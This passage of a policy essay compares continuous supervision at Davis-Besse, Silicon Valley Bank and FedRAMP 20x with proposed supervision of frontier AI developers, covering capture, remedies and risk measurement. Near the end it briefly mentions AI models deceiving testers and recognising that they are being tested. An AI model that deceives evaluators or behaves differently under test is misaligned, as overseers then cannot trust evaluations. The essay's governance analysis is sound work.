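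The NRC also had a chance to act shortly before the discovery. In 2001, after other plants found cracked nozzles, the NRC wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner asked for more time, and the NRC let the reactor run until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a wish to limit the owner's costs had strongly influenced this decision.

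Afterwards, an NRC task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. In 2003 the NRC ordered plants with similar reactors to inspect the reactor lids on a schedule based on how likely the nozzles were to crack. At Davis-Besse, the NRC reviewed 20 assessments by outside organisations and paid particular attention to the owner's safety culture before it was satisfied in 2009.

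After continuous oversight failed, the NRC relied heavily on periodic inspections and outside reviews. This makes sense because a specialist with the right equipment can find a crack that a resident inspector would miss. In 2010, tests during a refuelling shutdown found cracked nozzles in Davis-Besse's replacement lid, this time before the cracks had caused serious corrosion.

### Cloud security: checks every few days

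The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) certifies cloud services for use by US agencies. Under its older system, companies describe their security in long documents and independent assessors review it every year. By its own account, the programme was in crisis in late 2024. FedRAMP (2025) says final approvals were taking more than a year, and it had approved just over 350 services in 13 years.

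A new process called FedRAMP 20x, announced in March 2025, relies much more on software. A company that uses a firewall, for example, must first check that it is set to block unwanted traffic and then show that it does so, as FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) explains. Under the pilot rules in FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, companies had to repeat their automated checks at least every seven days for lower-risk services and every three days for moderate-risk ones. They had to check procedures that depend on people at least every three months.

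The pilot rules also dealt with several weaknesses that affect AI audits. If the checking software failed, the company had to treat the failure as a security flaw, so it couldn't ignore a gap in its records. Assessors had to test the checking process and find out whether it covered the whole service. They couldn't rely on screenshots, which show a system only at one moment. They also couldn't recommend whether FedRAMP should certify the service, which left them less room to favour a client.

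FedRAMP still includes yearly assessment. From 1 January 2027, an independent assessor must cover every security indicator each year, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026).

The programme has only just moved beyond its pilots. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reports that the AI search company Perplexity received the first full certification at the middle level of security. As of 3 November, seven services had full entry-level certificates and nearly 100 were in the process. No service had a full certificate at the highest level, which FedRAMP (2026) plans to offer in early 2027. FedRAMP will stop taking new applications under the old system on 11 June 2027, according to its *Important Dates for the Consolidated Rules for 2026*.

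The measured results so far provide little evidence about security. In June 2025 FedRAMP reported that approvals were taking 30 days or less from submission. But it had not yet listed any service approved under 20x, so continuous checks can't explain the faster approvals.

In July 2026, FedRAMP tested whether companies answer urgent messages, after warnings about a security emergency in 2025 had failed to reach many of them. FedRAMP (2026) reports that 652 services, or 99%, responded. It publicly named the ten that didn't and said they would lose their certification on 5 August unless they sent a plan to fix the problem by 4 August. That deadline came 28 days after the first test email, whereas the Fed spent more than six months drafting its agreement with Silicon Valley Bank. A regulator can act faster when the rule is simple and the penalty is settled in advance, but withdrawing a certificate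 from a small cloud service is also much easier than restricting a large bank.

Companies and assessors had mixed experiences of the second pilot. FedRAMP's summary (2026) lists "No more racing to complete paperwork just before an audit" among the benefits, which suggests that continuous checks can reduce last-minute tidying. But assessors were unsure how deeply to test.

Continuous monitoring also requires someone to review the data. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) found that four agencies varied in how well they followed three important cloud security practices. GAO told the State Department to fully carry out continuous monitoring of one system, including reviewing the monitoring material it was supposed to receive. An earlier GAO audit found that four other agencies only partially monitored some or all of the selected systems.

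FedRAMP certifies the security of a service, not the safety of the AI model behind it. An agency can learn something from Perplexity's certificate about how well the company protects its data, but nothing about whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

### When is this worth doing for AI?

Wills proposes a law that would require companies to accept supervision before training models above a computing threshold. Supervisors would start with regular reports and could then request documents or observe internal meetings. At first they might mainly spread good safety practices from one developer to another. In extreme cases, they could revoke a developer's licence.

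This plan is attractive because a government could learn about the technology before writing detailed rules for it. Supervisors would hear about new abilities while they were still secret, and could step up their oversight if the danger grew. Wills accepts that companies would not always know what supervisors expected of them, and that officials could use their powers arbitrarily or too aggressively. Silicon Valley Bank illustrates the opposite danger, that supervisors who can decide when to act may wait too long.

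Bennett tries to explain why only banking and nuclear power have dedicated teams that supervise firms continuously. He argues that this supervision is most useful when firms have strong reasons to game the rules, outsiders struggle to understand the business, and safety can deteriorate quickly. It is worth the expense only when accidents would be very damaging and there are few firms to watch. The US has 54 nuclear power plants, and the Fed applies its most intensive supervision to eight banks. Bennett counts only three to six US companies at the frontier of AI.

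A rough calculation shows why the stakes matter. Suppose each developer has a team of 20 supervisors that costs $10 million a year. To justify that cost, the team must cut the yearly chance of an accident by one percentage point if the accident would do $1 billion of damage, but by only 0.01 percentage points if it would do $100 billion. Teams for six developers would need 120 people, slightly more than the 100 that the chairs of the EU Code's safety chapter recommended for the AI Office's safety unit.

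FedRAMP relies on software and outside assessors because it already covers more than 650 services and is meant to cover thousands. If many more companies learned to build dangerous models, AI supervisors might have to oversee all but the largest this way.

Bennett warns that an industry's use of continuous supervision doesn't prove that the benefits exceed the costs. Nuclear power, for example, may have resident inspectors partly because nuclear accidents frighten people, and he thinks the industry is arguably over-regulated compared with others.

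### Regulators who grow too close

The main objection to continuous supervision is regulatory capture. A supervisor who hopes to work for a company may avoid annoying it, and Wills thinks this risk is especially high where companies pay much more than the government, as AI developers do. A supervisor who spends every day with a company's engineers may also start to share their view of which risks are normal.

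Continuous supervision makes capture more likely than fixed rules would, because supervisors have more contact with the firms they oversee and more discretion. They also usually promise to keep what they learn confidential, so if they decide to overlook a problem, few outsiders will be able to object.

Neither of the two failures shows that staff became too lenient because they worked closely with the company. The NRC's decision to let Davis-Besse keep running is the clearest sign of a regulator putting a company's interests first, but officials at headquarters made that decision, not the inspectors at the plant. At Silicon Valley Bank, the pressure to go easy on firms also seems to have come from above. Capture is also hard to tell from an honest mistake, because an inspector who ignores rust to keep a friendly plant manager happy leaves the same records as one who thinks the rust is harmless.

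Wills has collected remedies from other industries, including:

- moving supervisors to a different firm at least every five years;
- doing more of the work away from the firm's offices;
- making supervisors wait several years before they can join a firm they oversaw;
- examining the same question at several firms at once;
- having people from other organisations review the supervisors' work.

There is some evidence for rotating supervisors. A new team found six weaknesses in how Silicon Valley Bank managed its liquidity, six months after the previous team had given the bank's liquidity the top rating. The comparison isn't perfect, because the new team was preparing the bank for stricter rules and looked at how it managed liquidity, not how much it had. New supervisors also need time to learn, and the Fed's review found that this contributed to the delays. A regulator could stagger the moves.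 If three members of a 15-person team left each year, everyone would move on within five years, but 12 experienced people would always remain.

Outside review works only if the reviewers are independent of the work they review. Staff at the Fed's headquarters rated the San Francisco office's supervision of large banks "effective" or "strong" every year from 2019 to 2022, and in 2022 they praised the team supervising Silicon Valley Bank. Headquarters staff also took part in supervising large banks, so they were partly reviewing their own work. The Fed's review acknowledged that this dual role creates a potential conflict.

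Waiting periods could be harder to use in AI, because a researcher who leaves a developer to become a supervisor may have only a handful of other employers in the field. If the law bars supervisors from working for any of them for several years after they leave government, the best candidates may never join.

None of these measures would necessarily have sped up the agreement with Silicon Valley Bank, but a deadline might have. For example, the law could impose a restriction on any company that hasn't fixed a serious problem within 90 days, unless a named official explains in writing why the restriction shouldn't apply. A lenient supervisor could still avoid recording the problem, but could no longer leave a recorded problem unresolved past the deadline without a restriction or a written explanation.

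### No agreed measure of danger

The comparison with AI is weakest in measuring risk. Banks use figures such as value at risk, which might be the loss a bank expects to exceed on only one day in 100. Nuclear engineers estimate core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that would damage a reactor's fuel. People argue about the details, but if a plant's estimate rises tenfold, the owner and the regulator will agree that something has got worse.

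Frontier AI has no such measure. If a model deceives its testers in 4% of trials instead of 2%, the developer may reply that the test is unrealistic, and the supervisor may not be able to prove otherwise. Bennett thinks this strengthens the case for flexible supervision, because a fixed rule depends on an agreed measure even more than a supervisor does.

That is a good argument about how to look for problems, but a weaker one about how to get them fixed. The Fed's supervisors had well-established measures and strong legal powers, and they still felt they needed more evidence. An AI supervisor with a disputed test result would find it even harder to justify delaying a release. The law could instead require the developer to prove that its model is safe enough, but developers would object that they can't do so without an agreed measure either.

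An agreed measure can also give false reassurance. An estimate of core damage frequency includes only the accidents engineers have thought of and depends on how likely they think each one is. In 1993, both the industry and the NRC thought severe corrosion of a reactor lid was unlikely.

AI also changes faster. Silicon Valley Bank failed 16 months after its supervisors reported the six liquidity weaknesses. A developer that releases a major model about every 110 days would release four in that time. A supervisor as slow as the Fed was would almost always be dealing with an old model, and its original findings might no longer apply to any model in use.

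Charnock and colleagues also point out that federal law provides for on-site inspection of banks and nuclear plants, while the evaluators now working inside AI companies are there because the companies agreed to it.

An AI supervisor with enough access would have an advantage over bank and nuclear supervisors, because it could run the same model through the same dangerous situation thousands of times. Nobody can safely repeat a bank run or a reactor accident to see what would happen. The results would still need careful interpretation, because a model, unlike a reactor component, may recognise that it is in a test.
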